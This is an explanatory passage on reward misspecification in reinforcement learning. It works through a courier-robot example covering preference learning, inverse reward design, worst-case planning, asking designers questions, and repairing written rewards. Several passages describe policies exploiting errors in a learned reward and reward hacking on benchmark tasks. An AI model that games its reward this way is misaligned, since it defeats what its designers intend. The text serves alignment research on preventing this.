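Some tie-breakers concern options the agent never uses. The company may want its courier always to be *able* to return to the depot, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 covers such tasks, which they call modal. For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way the modal task does, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

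An engineer could list the ditches in one park that a courier can't climb out of and penalize entering each one. In the next park, the same kind of ditch might have a ramp. An ordinary reward depends on where the courier is and what it does, not on whether a ramp exists, so the engineer would have to write a new list for that park.

Skalse and Abate object to this for the same reason they object to risk-averse rewards tailored to one environment. The objection is weaker for a company that operates in one park. Such rules could still be worth the trouble for robots trained in simulation, because the simulator may understate how easily a robot slips into a ditch, and a rule against going near ditches allows for that error.

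#### Staying near a trusted policy

Somebody has to think of flowers before adding a flower penalty or a second reward for intact beds. Shihab and colleagues describe a tie-breaker that avoids this requirement by subtracting a penalty proportional to the distance between a policy's occupancy measure and that of a trusted optimal policy. If the company trusts A, C loses points for the time it spends in the beds, even if nobody has mentioned them.

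One test of this idea used a six-by-six grid with 252 equally short routes. Sixteen routes stayed within 0.01 of the best score when the penalty weight was 0.02, but only the trusted route did when the weight was 0.1.

The company needs a policy it already trusts, and distances between occupancy measures are hard to estimate for a real robot. The penalty also treats all differences alike, so a courier that passes the pond on the other side loses points too. Courier D loses none, because it has the same occupancy measure as A.

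### Learning style from people

Many designers can recognize a good style more easily than they can define it. A designer who has recordings of the movements she wants can train a classifier to distinguish them from the robot's own movements, then reward the robot for movements that the classifier labels as recorded. If she has no recordings, she can watch pairs of runs and say which she prefers.

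Most methods that learn from such preferences use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first run preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs under the reward the method is learning. The method adjusts this reward to make the designer's actual answers as likely as possible. If people prefer the careful courier to the one in the flower beds 88% of the time, the learned returns should differ by about 2.

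The model assumes that people can always choose between two options, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that sometimes they reasonably can't. For example, one courier may be much faster and another much gentler on the park. Researchers often discard such pairs, although they show where two aims conflict.

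Drago and colleagues let a person comparing two runs give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Their model learns a separate value for each objective. With two objectives and one plausible choice of settings, the model predicts an 88% chance that the person prefers a run that is better by 3 on both. If one run is better by 3 on one objective and worse by 3 on the other, it predicts a 95% chance that the person calls the runs incomparable.

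Allowing four answers makes the learning problem harder. With two or more objectives, any model that treats those answers sensibly in extreme cases provably has a non-convex loss, so an algorithm may settle on a poor fit. The method also produces a set of policies, each better than the others in some respect, and someone still has to choose one.

A more basic objection is that a learned reward is also an approximation, and a policy can exploit its errors too. If every clip shows an empty path, the learned reward will contain no information about flowers. The company can reduce this risk by choosing clips from places where tied policies disagree, and by using the learned reward only to choose among couriers that already deliver well. It can also hold back some comparisons and use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check the learned reward against them.

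### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer may know what she wants and still write the wrong formula. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this *specification uncertainty*. The designer could write down her preferences exactly if she had enough time, but with almost none she can't be sure which formula expresses them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the environment she has in mind. They describe each run by a list of features, such as the number of steps on grass, and calculate its return as a weighted sum of them. If w* is the list of true weights and w̃ the list she wrote, then

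P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

M is the training environment, and φ̃ contains the average features of the behavior that the written reward produces there. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the probability of w* before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so her choice counts only for how well it does compared with the alternatives.

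Suppose a robot can reach its target over dirt or across four squares of grass. The designer writes a reward that sends it over the dirt, though she could have written one that sends it across the grass. If she dislikes grass, at −1 per square, the two routes are worth 0 and −4 to her. With β = 1, she would write the reward she did with probability 1/(1 + e^−4), or 98%. If she likes grass, at +1 per square, the probability is 2%. Someone who initially thought both preferences equally likely should now be 98% sure that she dislikes grass.

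The training environment contains no lava, so every reward the designer could have written leads to a route without any. The formula therefore gives the same result for a lava weight of −10, 0 or +10, and her choice of reward is no evidence about which is right. A robot that takes her reward literally would use whatever weight that reward happens to give lava, while one that uses the formula would remain uncertain about the weight.

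#### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Uncertainty helps only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose the three lava weights are equally likely and the robot loses 1 point per step. One route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten.

| Weight on lava | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
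| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximizes the average over plausible rewards drives into the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their experiments, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, because they draw a limited sample of plausible rewards, which may not include one that penalizes every dangerous terrain at once.

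They tested the method on maps with dirt, grass and a target, then added lava to 5% of the squares. When terrain could be identified directly, a robot using the method avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the written reward literally. On a harder map, where lava registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on another, the robot went to a target that registered as one on both. Without a direct lava signal, it still did well if the reward used raw sensor readings. It did less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target and the reward used those labels. The method then had to find weights on the raw readings that matched behavior based on the labels, and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

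These small simulations used artificial designers and rewards that were weighted sums. Calculating Z also means working out what the robot would do under many other rewards, which is slow in a complex environment.

#### Asking the designer

Cautious planning makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask.

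*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, the best on offer, and never notices that the reward ignores whether a flight is overnight. The original method learns only that the $7 flight is best. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would make the assistant pick a $6 overnight flight and another that would make it pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favorite, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

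In simulations, as few as five answers to small random questions led to better choices in new environments than the original method did, and carefully selected questions worked even better. The simulated designers answered according to the formula the method assumes, but real people may not.

Designers can answer a question about a reward more easily when it comes with a specific situation. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the program propose new environments where the plausible rewards lead to different behavior. The designer checks how the robot behaves under her reward in each environment and revises the reward. In a simplified driving task, this exposed harder cases and improved the reward faster than waiting for failures. In CoinRun, such a program might propose a level with the coin in the middle if its plausible rewards included both "get the coin" and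 "reach the end." *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines batches of questions with cautious planning, so a robot can act safely while some answers are missing.

Language models also have to choose between guessing and asking. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), agents do worse when a task leaves out important details, and they recover part of the loss if they can ask about those details. Models differ widely in how they use the chance to ask. One benchmark penalizes them both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

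#### Details that were there all along

The flowers are a harder case for inverse reward design than the lava, which was missing from the training environment. The flowers were in the park from the start, and the method assumes that a designer's reward works reasonably well in the environment she wrote it for.

Suppose the company could have written its reward with or without a flower penalty, and a courier drives through the beds on half its runs unless the penalty is included. If the company considers a run that damages the flowers 2 points worse, leaving out the penalty lowers its average outcome by 1 point a run. With β = 1, it would leave the penalty out 27% of the time, while a company that doesn't mind the damage would do so 50% of the time. Someone using this method who starts out thinking the two equally likely would therefore see the missing penalty and lower the probability that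 the company cares about flowers from 50% to 35%, even though the omission was an oversight.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* makes a related criticism. In its test environments, the written rewards lead to very poor behavior, so the assumption of a nearly optimal designer fails. The method it proposes keeps the written reward and learns a correction from people's preferences:

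new reward = written reward + correction

People compare runs of the policy trained on the current reward with runs of a reference policy, which may be an older system or a simple hand-written one. The method is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it already ranks the runs as people do. Where the rankings differ, the method is biased toward lowering the reward of the rejected run rather than raising the reward of the other, because many written rewards fail by scoring bad behavior too highly. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, it did as well as or better than the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed far fewer comparisons to reach good performance.

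If two runs tie on reward but the person prefers one of them, the method counts this as a disagreement. If the company used A as the reference and people preferred its runs to C's, the method would lower the reward for driving through flower beds without anyone having to write a penalty. The method would still depend on the person noticing the flowers in the video.
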